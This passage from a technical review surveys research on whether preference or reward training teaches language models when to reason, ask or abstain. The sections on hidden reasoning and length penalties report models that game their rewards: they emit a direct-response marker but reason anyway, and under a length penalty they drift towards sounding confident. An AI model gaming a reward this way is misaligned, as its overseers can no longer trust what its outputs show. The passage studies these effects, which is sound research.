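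One of their examples shows thinking that a simple question didn't need. When asked for the smallest breed of dog, a trained model drafted an answer naming the chihuahua and giving its height as 15 to 23 centimetres. It then wrote that the draft could use some interesting facts. The final response added that exceptional chihuahuas can be as small as 25 centimetres, which is above the range in the draft.

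Bhaskar and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, compare how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct planned its responses to the 1,024 WildBench prompts before and after GRPO. Before GRPO, the model tended to outline sections and subsections and work through them in order. Afterwards it was more likely to start with the user's constraints, group related ideas, and return to earlier parts of the plan to revise them. For the nurses' rota, that would mean noting who can't work nights before filling in any shifts. The comparison relies on another language model's reading of the thoughts, and it doesn't prove that the new style caused the better responses. But one would hope to see better planning if training selects thoughts by their results.

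Models that had learned to think from mathematics did worse at chat than models trained with RLMT. Bhaskar and colleagues tested four mathematics models, trained either on verifiable rewards or on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Their averages across the three chat tests and a creative writing test ranged from 8.2 to 37.4, compared with 42.4 to 54.1 for the four fine-tuned RLMT models. Training the best mathematics model, OpenThinker2-7B, with RLMT raised its average from 37.4 to 40.5. The comparison between the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, because the mathematics models also lacked the RLMT models' practice with chat requests and had no direct counterparts.

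### Where thinking lost

Averages conceal several tests on which thinking made the RLMT models worse. These are four of the larger losses after GRPO:

| Model | Test | Thinking | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 67.3 | 72.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Creative writing | 80.9 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 45.2 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Simple constraints, such as avoiding commas (IFEval) | 57.1 | 61.2 |

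A model that chose when to think could avoid some of these losses. Across the seven main tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 40.2 with thinking and 38.7 without. If one model could think on five of the tests and respond directly on MMLU-Redux and PopQA, a factual recall test where thinking also lowered the score, it would average 41.3 and generate far fewer tokens on the factual questions. Choosing question by question could raise the average further, since thinking may help on many MMLU-Redux questions even though it lowers the total.

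This estimate combines two models with different parameters, so it doesn't measure the benefit of thinking for either one. The benefit can also change sign during training. Before GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 70.6 on MMLU-Redux with thinking and 64.8 without. After GRPO, the thinking version was almost unchanged at 70.0, while the direct version had improved to 71.7. A model that learned early in training to think about such questions would have had to learn to stop later.

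Even if a model were free to skip thinking, a preference reward might not teach it to do so on these tests, because the reward model may not detect when thinking makes a response worse. Both versions did poorly on IFEval, which Bhaskar and colleagues attribute to reward models having difficulty telling whether a response obeyed an instruction such as "do not use commas". The choice of reward model also affects where thinking helps. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained with Skywork-V2, a stronger reward model, thinking raised the chat average from 33.1 to 39.0 but lowered the MMLU-Redux score from 55.6 to 47.7. With ArmoRM, thinking raised the chat score by six points but lowered the creative writing score by almost eight.

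To test where thinking helps, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their thinking model with the direct one on 200 instructions from each of 20 categories. Thinking helped with marketing and health as well as with research and calculation, which suggests that it's useful even for problems without a definite answer. But the ranking of the categories varied a lot with the judge and the thought prompt, so the researchers could not conclude which category benefited most. This disagreement makes the judges' verdicts a noisy guide to when a model should think.

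Another problem with these comparisons is that the direct models could still reason in their visible responses. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Wu and colleagues' direct model got 77.6 per cent right and their model with generic thoughts got 78.2 per cent. When the researchers asked for only the final number, accuracy fell to 51.3 per cent for the direct model and 21.4 per cent for the thinking model. The thinking model had apparently been doing most of its arithmetic in the response, where the judge could see it. Only 2.2 per cent of the human-written training instructions concerned mathematics, so training put little pressure on the model to calculate in its thoughts.

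### A thought before every response

Neither method let the model skip thinking. The generic prompt used by Wu and colleagues set a fixed format with a place for thoughts, although its wording ("You can write down your thought process before responding") made them sound optional. The researchers added outputs that broke the format to the training pairs as rejected examples, so a model that answered directly would probably have learned not to do it again. Under RLMT, the fine-tuning examples all contained a plan, and the prompt for models without fine-tuning stated that the assistant plans first.

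Every output in the two experiments contained a thought, so comparing outputs gave no information about whether to think. The experiments show that preferences can teach a model how to think, but they don't test whether preferences can teach it when to think. Wu and colleagues suggest that direct responses might work better in some situations and that a model that could switch between thinking and responding directly might improve further, but they did not test this.

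A proper test would start with a model that thinks on some attempts and responds directly on others. An ordinary reward model would score only the responses, with no reward or penalty for thinking or for skipping it. The researchers would then measure how often the model thinks on different kinds of prompt. A search of research from 2026 found no such experiment, though one may exist.

Several studies come close to testing whether general preference training can teach a model when to reason. *RRC* (2026) trains models on open-ended requests with reward models built from preference data, but in its reasoning setting, the model always reasons before it responds. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also scores the thinking. GPT-4o turns each preference pair into a checklist of what the better response took into account, such as the user's intent or a trade-off, and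 the model being trained gets extra reward when its output covers the items. This could improve the thoughts, but it also rewards thinking whether or not it improves the response.

Other studies let the model choose whether to think but train it with rewards that aren't based on preferences. In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, the reward combines an automatic check of the answer with a bonus for short outputs. *AdaThinking-E* reports that plain GRPO led the model to stop thinking, and attributes this to the way GRPO assigns credit. One token selects the mode and the rest supply the answer, but GRPO gives all of them credit for the same overall result. Preference rewards could have the same problem, because they usually score the whole response.

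*Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) uses reward models to train a model that can answer with or without thinking. For each query, the method generates several outputs in each mode, scores them all, and compares them both within and between modes. The missing experiment would also need to compare outputs between modes. But this method forces the model to produce both kinds of output and adds a reward for the choice of mode, so it trains the model directly on when to think.

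Some evidence suggests that rewarding only results can push a model towards thinking. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* examined GRPO with a reward based only on whether the final answer was correct. Among responses to the same problem, the ones GRPO reinforced looked more like thinking than the ones it penalised. A single training step based on these rewards and penalties was enough to shift the model towards its thinking mode. The reward was verifiable rather than preference-based, and a general shift towards thinking is not the same as learning when to think. The result still suggests that a reward can affect whether a model thinks without scoring that choice directly.

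The missing experiment would also need to check whether the model still reasons after it chooses a direct response. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) warns that a model rewarded more for correct direct answers may learn to output the marker for a direct response and then reason anyway. Some developers try to prevent this by limiting the length of direct responses, but a single limit works poorly because one high enough for hard questions leaves plenty of room for hidden reasoning on easy ones.

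### Length bias and length control

Even if a model learned to choose when to reason under a preference reward, it might have learned the wrong thing. Reward models often give higher scores to longer responses, regardless of how helpful they are. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites work by Singhal and colleagues, first released in 2023, for this length bias, and lists similar biases towards extra paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks. Wu and colleagues saw the effect in their own training, where their direct model's responses grew by about 15 per cent in a single round without length control.

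Newer reward models do not consistently favour longer responses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model pad them to an average of 477. An unbiased reward model would prefer a correct solution to a wrong one equally often at either length. An older reward model strongly favoured the padded solutions but did no better than chance with solutions of normal length. Several newer ones marked padded solutions down, sometimes below short wrong answers. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. On a broader test, however, Skywork-V2, one of the newer models, still tended to score longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.27 between length and score, compared with 0.61 for the older model. Some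 of that correlation may be justified, since longer responses can be better.

Developers can control for response length when they train the reward model or when they use its scores. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances the lengths of the responses in the reward model's training data. It also treats the reward as a quality score plus a fixed amount for each unit of length, so the quality score is less likely to reflect length.

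Wu and colleagues instead adjusted the judge's scores before choosing their training pairs:

adjusted score = standardised score − ρ × standardised length

Standardising expresses each value as the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that prompt. With ρ at 0.5, a response that scores one standard deviation above average but is two standard deviations longer than average ends up with a score of zero, the same as an average response. The researchers used the smallest ρ that stopped the preferred responses from being longer, on average, than the rejected ones.

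Controlling length can have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork-V2 and a penalty for every token in the response. At the strongest setting, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 per cent, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected the training towards sounding confident, which reward models also favour. Fein and colleagues found that adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer made a reward model much less likely to choose it. If thinking makes a response sound more certain, a preference reward could favour thinking even after developers have removed the length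 bias.

Whether a length control works also depends on how researchers measure it. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that almost eliminated the correlation between length and reward across all prompts, cutting its average size from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four newer reward models now gave longer ones lower scores. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the one that would affect a choice between thinking and responding directly.

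Length bias could look like a learned decision to reason. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 to the score for every extra hundred words, whatever they contain. Thinking makes an essay 200 words longer and a reply to "hello" five words longer, but improves neither. It therefore raises the essay's score by 0.2 and the reply's by 0.005. With the drift penalty b at 0.1, a model that starts out thinking half the time would end up thinking before 88 per cent of essays and 51 per cent of replies to greetings. Its thinking rate would rise with the apparent difficulty of the task, as it might if the model were tracking the real benefit of thinking.

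Length bias could also teach a model to skip useful thinking. After one round of training in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, responses written after thinking averaged 1,431 characters with the specific prompt, against 2,787 for the direct model. A judge biased towards length would have favoured the direct responses if it had compared the two kinds. An overcorrected reward model creates the opposite problem by penalising longer responses. If it subtracted 0.1 per hundred words, and thinking added a hundred words of explanation to a solution that was correct either way, the share of such problems on which the model thinks would fall from half to 27 per cent. That might seem sensible on easy mathematics, but the model would cut back just as much on harder problems where thinking had corrected the answers if the reward model did not score the corrected answers higher.

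## Experiments that train the decision directly

Researchers who want a model to think selectively usually train that choice directly, with a reward or a data filter designed for it. Their experiments show what they had to add to an ordinary reward to make a model selective, and what happened when they left out one of those additions. Most of the experiments used verifiable rewards, so they are weak evidence about preference training. But a general preference signal without the additions would face many of the same obstacles.

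### Preference pairs that left a model always thinking

The clearest failure is in *Ada-RS*, a paper from PayPal. It aimed to train Qwen3-8B to think only when needed while serving customers of a simulated online shop. At each step the model could call a software tool, such as a product search or a transaction look-up, and an automatic test checked whether it had picked the right tool and filled in the right details. The training set held 15,000 of these calls from 8,026 synthetic conversations.

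*Ada-RS* reports a baseline trained with DPO on pairs that ranked correct responses above wrong ones and shorter correct responses above longer correct ones. The trained model still thought before every response. The paper concludes that preference optimisation alone does not reliably teach a model when to deliberate.

The full method puts a price on thinking and varies it with the prompt:

score = correct − α × s × t

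Here "correct" is 1 or 0, t is the number of sentences of thinking, and s is the solve rate, the share of sampled responses to the prompt that were correct. With α at 0.01, the penalty for ten sentences of thinking is 0.1 on a prompt that the model always solves and 0.017 on one that it solves once in six attempts.

For every prompt, the researchers sampled three responses with thinking and three without, and paired them up. They then filtered the pairs at random, with a higher chance of keeping pairs that differed more in score. The filter always kept the pair with the largest difference. It kept a pair whose difference was 0.1 smaller 37 per cent of the time, and one whose difference was 0.5 smaller less than 1 per cent of the time. It therefore kept mostly pairs of a correct and a wrong response on prompts where some responses failed, and favoured pairs of a direct and a wordy response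 where all succeeded.

With the penalty and the filter but otherwise ordinary DPO, the model still thought every time and made the right decision only 63.8 per cent of the time. The researchers then added a likelihood term, which trains the model to give the preferred response a high absolute probability. The thinking rate fell to 6.1 per cent, accuracy rose to 89.2 per cent, and average output shrank from 452 tokens to 88.

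The likely reason, which the researchers did not test, is that DPO measures probabilities only relative to the starting model. If Qwen3-8B initially left its thinking block empty once in a million attempts, raising that to once in ten thousand would count as much in DPO as raising it from 0.5 to 50 per cent, but users would not notice the smaller change. DPO can also satisfy a pair by making the rejected response less probable. The likelihood term depends on the actual probability of the preferred response, so it keeps raising that probability until direct responses become common. In effect, it teaches the model to imitate a selected set of responses, many of them direct.

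This weakens the general claim about preference optimisation. The version without the likelihood term had samples from both modes and an explicit penalty on thinking. Its training signal therefore clearly favoured skipping thought on easy prompts, but it still failed. Much of the failure must come from how DPO used the pairs, which could have spoiled a general preference signal just as easily.

The baseline also didn't use a general preference signal. Its preferences came from a rule that favors brevity, which already targets thinking, rather than from judgments of which response was more helpful. The experiment covered only one synthetic domain and one model, with little tuning. It supports only the conclusion that DPO without a likelihood term did not stop Qwen3-8B from always thinking.

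It is also unclear how selective the successful model was. It thought on 6.1 per cent of prompts, but the researchers do not report whether those were the prompts where thinking helped. The model had also nearly stopped thinking altogether. It averaged 0.94 tokens of thinking per response, or about 15 tokens (roughly one sentence) when it did think.

How often the model thought depended heavily on α, the penalty for thinking. The researchers also combined their filter with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With α at 0.005, the model thought on 4.2 per cent of prompts and made the right decision 88.0 per cent of the time. With α at 0.001, it thought on 94.0 per cent and its accuracy was 73.4 per cent. This fivefold reduction in an already small penalty moved the model from rarely thinking to nearly always thinking, much as the formula for a single prompt predicts when the drift penalty is weak.

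### How the choice collapses

Reinforcement learning can fail in the opposite direction. In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) first fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on long and short solutions to the same problems, each beginning with a marker showing which kind it was, so that the model could produce both with similar ease. They then trained it on about 40,000 mathematics problems with a verifiable reward. A correct short response received a reward of 1, a correct long one somewhat less, and a wrong answer of either kind −1.

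With ordinary GRPO, thinking almost disappeared. Within 120 steps, fewer than ten of the 1,024 responses the model generated at each step were long. It gave short responses to both hard and easy problems.

Fang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the way GRPO spreads each update over an output. Their version averages over all the tokens, so the token that selects the mode gets about 1/400 of the weight in a 400-token response and 1/10,000 in a 10,000-token one. The shorter response therefore has about 25 times as much influence on the choice of mode. This can't be the whole explanation, because a wrong short response has the same extra influence and should push the model back towards thinking. Easy problems may cause the net shift away from thinking, since they produce the shortest responses and hence the largest updates. *AdaThinking-E* explains its own model's collapse in a similar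 way.

Thinkless addresses this by updating the mode token separately, with a fixed weight of 1/1,000 regardless of output length. The share of long responses rose at first because they were more often correct, then fell as the short ones improved. A weight of 0.5 made the model sort problems between the modes sooner. Fang and colleagues warn that this can happen too soon, because the model may settle on thinking for problems it would have learned to solve directly with more practice.

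The finished model used thinking mode on all of the AIME problems, 52 per cent of MATH-500 and 13 per cent of GSM8K. On AIME it got 27.3 per cent right, close to the original model's 28.0 per cent, while using well under half the tokens. On MATH-500 its accuracy fell by about four points. Fang and colleagues also tried having a separate 7-billion-parameter model judge each problem's difficulty and choose the mode. This judge chose thinking for only 47 per cent of the AIME problems, and accuracy fell to 16.7 per cent. A model that learns from its own successes and failures has information that a separate judge of difficulty doesn't.

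Collapse can also undo a decision that a model has already learned. *AdaCoT* (2025) describes a method that teaches a model when to think by fine-tuning, then adjusts that choice by reinforcement learning, with two penalty coefficients that make thinking more or less likely. According to the paper, a later stage of training with a biased mix of prompts can push the model into always thinking or never thinking. If the last stage contained only competition mathematics, for instance, thinking would help on nearly every prompt. To prevent collapse, the method excludes from the update the token that determines whether the model thinks, so training in such a stage can improve the responses without changing the choice.

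This protects a decision learned earlier but doesn't teach a new one. It also suggests a risk for developers who teach the choice first, because general preference training afterwards could unintentionally change how often the model thinks.

AdaptThink, Zhang and colleagues' method, avoids collapse mainly by forcing sampling from both modes. It treats the choice of mode as a constrained problem, in which the model should respond directly as often as it can without becoming less accurate than it was before training. To apply the constraint, Zhang and colleagues measured the original model's accuracy on each problem in advance and compared the accuracy of new responses with it. The fixed bonus for direct responses loosens the constraint.

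*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* compares trained models from several of these studies, all built on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Fang and colleagues used. The table gives that model's accuracy before the training and the trained models' thinking rates, in per cent. The bottom row shows the paper's own method.

| | AIME 2024 | Minerva | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 28.6 | 26.2 | 62.1 | 43.6 |
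| Thinkless | 100.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 97.2 |
| AdaptThink, no bonus | 88.7 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 59.5 |
| AdaptThink, bonus of 0.05 | 55.8 | 15.3 | 28.2 | 27.7 |
| Thinking-Based Non-Thinking | 98.3 | 88.7 | 70.6 | 79.3 |

The row without a bonus is unusual because its reward did not specifically favour direct responses, yet the model still skipped thinking on 40 per cent of OlympiadBench. The experiment is similar to the one missing from the work on preference rewards, with forced samples from both modes and a checked answer in place of a judge. It suggests that rewarding results alone can make a model selective about when to think, once training provides samples from both modes to compare. A limit on output length may have helped, since thinking that exceeds the limit produces no answer and is scored as wrong. Many of the model's direct responses were also very long, which makes the 40 per cent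 less impressive.

The Minerva results also distinguish difficulty from the benefit of thinking. Minerva was about as hard as AIME 2024 for the original model, yet the model with the 0.05 bonus thought on only 15 per cent of Minerva problems, compared with 56 per cent of AIME problems. Its accuracy on Minerva was 25.9 per cent, almost the same as before training, so skipping thought there made little difference to accuracy. A policy that tracks the benefit of thinking would behave this way, but so might one that responds to the style of AIME problems.

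### A reward model in the loop

*Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* comes closest to using preferences to train the choice of when to reason. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 mathematics models on 1.7 million examples. The mathematics, code and science problems included R1's thinking, while simple queries had direct answers. The simple queries came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, after a classifier had removed those that needed complex reasoning.

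The models had therefore been trained on examples that paired thinking with mathematics and direct answers with chat before any reward model scored them. In one of the paper's examples, a trained 7-billion-parameter model answers "Can you help me please?" without thinking. The selection of data is enough to explain this, as it is for R1's reply to "hello".

In the second stage, the model wrote four responses to each of 76,000 queries, two with thinking and two without. If a query had a definite answer, a rule scored the responses. Otherwise, the scores came from a reward model built for Tülu 3, an open project on training language models after their initial training on text prediction. The reward model's raw score is a general preference signal.

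Training used the score differently from ordinary preference training. The algorithm averaged the scores for each mode and added 0.2 to the average for direct responses. It then gave a reward of 1 to every response in the mode whose average was then higher, and 0 to every response in the other mode. This reward applied only to the token that selects the mode. A second reward, for the best response within each mode, applied to all the tokens, including that one. Preferences therefore determined which mode was rewarded on a general query, but the method still trained the decision directly.

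The margin sets how much thinking must raise the average score to be preferred, but it is not equally strict for all queries. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, one more correct answer out of two raises the average by 0.5, well above the margin. On a general query, a gap of 0.2 corresponds to winning about 55 per cent of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, if the reward model's scores are on that scale. Once thinking exceeds the margin, the algorithm ignores how large the benefit is.

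The researchers sampled responses in both modes and used a reward model to determine which mode was better for each prompt, favouring the shorter responses in near-ties. They then measured how often the model picked the better mode when free to choose, which they call Hybrid Accuracy. On MATH-500, Hybrid Accuracy rose from 34.2 per cent after fine-tuning to 71.9 per cent after reinforcement learning for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 41.4 to 54.4 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

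These gains look smaller when compared with simple alternatives. Choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so the smaller model barely beat chance. After fine-tuning, the larger model thought often at every difficulty level. If it nearly always thought, its score of 34.2 per cent implies that direct responses were better on about two thirds of the problems, and never thinking would have scored about 66 per cent. This comparison is rough, because the researchers determined the better mode from each model's own responses, and training may have changed how often each mode was better.

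Changes in how often the models think are better evidence of selectivity. After reinforcement learning, the larger model thought less often on the easier levels of MATH-500. During training, its overall thinking rate on that test fell, while the smaller model's rose. Both models were trained with the same method and queries, so the difference probably came from what each could solve without thinking. One would expect this difference if each model chose to think when thinking helped it.

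These results don't isolate the effect of the preference signal. The researchers measured Hybrid Accuracy only on MATH-500, but in training the reward model scored queries without definite answers. Chat performance improved in the second stage, with the larger model's Arena-Hard score rising from 14.0 to 26.0, but that score doesn't measure whether the model thought on the right requests.

The researchers also tried DPO on the same queries, starting from the fine-tuned model, but Hybrid Accuracy for the larger model rose only from 34.2 to 37.1 per cent. DPO also hardly affected the choice to think in Ada-RS and in the baseline that Zhang and colleagues trained to favour short outputs. All three studies used DPO in a fairly plain form, and none used people's judgements of ordinary requests, so they are stronger evidence about the algorithm than about preferences.

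### Rewards that pull towards reasoning

Most of these methods penalize thinking. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* examines whether a reward without that penalty leads models to think more or less. The researchers ran GRPO on Qwen3 models of three sizes with thinking switched off. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer to a mathematics problem and −1 for a wrong one.

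The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17 to 43 per cent. Its responses grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and expressions such as "wait" and "alternatively" went from 1.3 per response to 13. The researchers identified eight dimensions of the original model's internal activations that separated its thinking mode from its other mode. Resetting just those dimensions in the trained model to their original values removed 75 per cent of the gain in accuracy. Training had mostly given the model access to reasoning it could already do in thinking mode.

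To find the cause, the researchers scored how much each response resembled thinking. They compared the probability the original model gave the text after a prompt in thinking mode with the probability it gave the same text after an empty thinking block. They then looked at the advantages, GRPO's normalised scores.

When one response in a group of five was correct, it received an advantage of +1.79, and each wrong one received −0.45. When four were correct, each received +0.45, and the wrong one received −1.79. A correct response therefore had the most influence when it was the only one in its group. These lone correct responses also resembled thinking the most. They had a higher resemblance score than a randomly sampled response 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with 40.5 per cent for correct responses in groups where four were correct.

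Much of that pattern may only reflect difficulty, because hard problems call for more reasoning. Comparing responses to the same problem removes this effect. Correct responses still resembled thinking more than wrong ones did, by 1.6 to 5.9 percentage points depending on how many responses in the group were correct. The difference is small, but GRPO can act on it at every step.

The researchers also measured how far a single gradient step moved the original model's activations towards thinking mode. They based the step on 20 sampled responses to each of 256 problems. On their scale, 0 is the original model with thinking off and 1 is thinking mode.

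| Weighting of the responses | Movement towards thinking mode |
|---|---|
| GRPO's advantages | +0.0075 |
| Correct responses only | +0.0072 |
| Wrong responses only | +0.0057 |
| Advantages shuffled within each group | −0.0022 |
| Same weight for every response | +0.0006 |

Reinforcing correct responses and penalising wrong ones both moved the model towards thinking. Merely training on the model's own text had almost no effect in the two controls, so the movement depended on which responses received which advantages. A full training run moved the same model 0.56 of the way.

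A preference reward could push in the same direction wherever judges favour responses that contain careful reasoning. On casual messages, judges may well prefer responses without it. This experiment used only mathematics and did not give the model a choice of mode.

### Reasoning that escapes the price

*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* shows that a model can avoid a penalty for thinking by reasoning in its response. In one experiment, a correct answer earned a reward of 2 after a direct response and 1 after thinking, while a wrong answer earned −1 after a direct response and 0 after thinking. The share of supposedly direct responses containing words such as "wait" and "alternatively" rose from 3.9 per cent after 100 training steps to 17.9 per cent after 300 and 94.2 per cent after 500.

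The remedy sets a separate length limit for each problem. The solution a model writes after thinking should contain little further reasoning, so its length indicates how long a direct response needs to be. The researchers set the limit at twice the average length of those solutions and gave a score of −2 to any direct response that exceeded it. After 500 training steps with this limit, 5.1 per cent of direct responses contained telltale words. The model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 37.0 per cent before training to 41.0 per cent, while it used less than half as many tokens.

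Hidden reasoning also affects how to interpret other thinking rates. AutoThink is another method that rewards correct direct answers more highly. On AIME 2024, direct responses from its first stage averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for responses with thinking. AdaptThink's direct responses on the same test averaged 5,468 tokens without a bonus and 4,076 with the 0.05 bonus, despite a limit on their length. Thinkless had the shortest direct responses, at only about 400 tokens on the tests where it gave any. But it needed about two million fine-tuning examples to separate its two modes, 50 times as many as it used in reinforcement learning.

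*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* found hidden reasoning of this kind in models that let users switch thinking off. It recommends using more examples of direct answers and training in separate phases.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) made use of this tendency in *When to Continue Thinking*. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that thinking was finished. Before the new training, models resumed reasoning anyway on 42.6 per cent of AIME problems but only 9.4 per cent of MATH-500 problems. When the researchers excluded those responses, the share of AIME problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 73 to 47 per cent. So the models already tended to reason more on the harder test without any reward aimed at that choice, although their earlier training had consisted largely of written reasoning.

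The researchers then trained the models with a verifiable reward and a length penalty. In the main version, the penalty applied only when all the sampled answers in a group were correct, and only to answers longer than the shortest one. After this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model resumed reasoning on 80.6 per cent of AIME problems and 2.6 per cent of GSM8K problems. Its outputs were on average 32.5 per cent shorter than with plain GRPO, and its accuracy was 1.2 points lower.

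This reward has no term for the mode. It penalises length except while the model is still making mistakes, and that was enough to produce a sharp difference between easy and hard tests. An ordinary reward model has no such exception, so if it penalised length, it would do so whether or not the answers were correct, unless its scores for correctness happened to outweigh the penalty.

### The studies compared

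The table covers the main training runs.

| Study | Training signal | Both modes sampled? | Price on thinking? | Thinking rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ada-RS*, plain DPO | Correctness, then brevity | Probably | Indirect, through brevity | 100% |
| *Ada-RS*, no likelihood term | Correctness minus a penalty, filtered pairs | Yes, forced | Yes | 100% |
| *Ada-RS*, full DPO version | The same, with a likelihood term | Yes, forced | Yes | 6.1% |
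| Fang and colleagues, plain GRPO | Checked answer | Yes, at first | Yes | Near 0% |
| Fang and colleagues, separate mode update | Checked answer | Yes | Yes | 13% (GSM8K), 100% (AIME) |
| *AdaCoT* | Fine-tuning, then a reward with adjustable penalties | Yes, in fine-tuning | Yes | Varies with the penalties |
| Zhang and colleagues, no bonus | Checked answer | Yes, forced | No | 60% (OlympiadBench), 89% (AIME 2024) |
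| Zhang and colleagues, bonus of 0.05 | Checked answer | Yes, forced | Yes | 28% (OlympiadBench), 56% (AIME 2024) |
| *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* | Checked answer, or reward model on general queries | Yes, forced | Yes, a margin of 0.2 | On MATH-500, fell for the 7B model and rose for the 1.5B model |
| *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* | Checked answer | No, direct only | No | No choice of mode; responses grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens (8B model) |
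| *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* | Checked answer, with a length limit for each problem | Yes | Yes | 71% (AMC 2023), 98% (AIME 2024) |
| *When to Continue Thinking* | Checked answer, with a length penalty once all answers are correct | No, direct prompt only | Yes, through length | Resumed reasoning on 2.6% (GSM8K), 80.6% (AIME) |

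## What preference training does to asking, searching and abstaining

Besides reasoning, a model can ask the user a question, look something up, or decline to answer. Preference training usually has no separate score for these choices either. Researchers have measured some of them before and after preference training, but nobody seems to have done this for the choice to reason. By the earlier formula, training makes a model ask more often if the judge scores questions above direct answers. But the judge's scores may not match the benefit to the user, because a question helps the user only after the judge has finished reading.

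### Questions before and after preference training

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared the questions people and models asked at the same points in a conversation. The researchers used 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and charity appeals. At each turn taken by the helper, teacher or fundraiser, they gave a model the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then sorted the messages by type. A clarifying question checks what the other person meant, while a follow-up question asks for more information. In the emotional support conversations, 27.9 per cent of the human helpers' messages were follow-up questions and 3.1 per cent were clarifying questions. GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 10.8 per cent of its messages and never asked a clarifying question.

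GPT-3.5's training is not public, so the researchers also tested versions of Llama 7B before and after training on human preferences. The last column of the table shows how closely the timing of clarifying questions matched the human helpers', measured by Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The human figure is the agreement between two counsellors who continued the same conversations.

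| | Follow-up questions (% of messages) | Clarifying questions (% of messages) | Agreement on clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human helpers | 27.9 | 3.1 | 48.5 |
| Llama 7B, fine-tuned | 15.2 | 2.2 | 14.4 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.2 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| The same, then PPO | 12.1 | 2.6 | 6.5 |

Preference training cut follow-up questions by a fifth to a quarter. The rate of clarifying questions hardly changed, and the drop after DPO was only one or two messages. But after training, a smaller share of the models' clarifying questions came where human helpers also asked a question. A model can therefore ask as often as before but choose worse times to ask. For the same reason, a model shouldn't be judged by its thinking rate alone. This evidence is weak, because each model asked at most a few dozen clarifying questions, and a helper's decision to ask doesn't prove that a question was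 needed.

A second experiment supports this. Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with DPO on UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset, and tested ten versions saved during training. The longer the model trained, the less it agreed with the helpers about when to ask (correlations of −0.70 for follow-up questions and −0.78 for clarifying ones). Supervised fine-tuning had shown no such trend. The preference data may explain the decline, since 18.4 per cent of the rejected responses contained a question, compared with 13.8 per cent of the preferred ones. Nobody had set out to discourage questions, so the effect was emergent.

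Telling GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary did not solve the problem. Follow-up questions rose to 42.3 per cent of its messages, far above the human rate, and its agreement with the helpers on clarifying questions was slightly worse than chance.

### Why a judge of single turns undervalues a question

Suppose a manager asks for a rota for next week without mentioning nights. Of the managers who send this message, 60 per cent want only day shifts covered and the rest want nights as well. If a suitable rota is worth 1, answering immediately with a day-shift rota is worth 0.6 on average. Asking about nights first leads to a suitable rota for 90 per cent of managers, but the extra exchange takes some of the manager's time, which lowers the value by 0.1, so asking is worth 0.8 on average.

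Now suppose someone other than the manager judges the two responses. This judge reads the message in the usual way and sees a good rota for day shifts, so the direct answer scores close to 1. The question contains no rota, and the judge can't see the one that would follow, so the question might score 0.3 for being sensible. Answering then appears better by about 0.7, although asking is actually better by 0.2. Adding more judges won't correct this if most of them read the message the same way.

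Even if the reward model mistakenly scored direct answers only 0.2 higher than questions, training with a drift penalty b of 0.1 would reduce how often a model asks from 50 to 12 per cent. With a difference of 0.7, the model would ask about once in 1,100 attempts.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A user wanted a function to split a text file into words. One response supplied code that also converted the text to lower case and removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. The other asked what the user needed. A language model judging helpfulness preferred the code. An automatic check gave both responses zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the researchers simulated the next two or three turns, however, the question scored much higher than the code. Verifiable rewards can therefore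 also undervalue questions if the check comes before the user has replied.

### Judging a question by the conversation that follows

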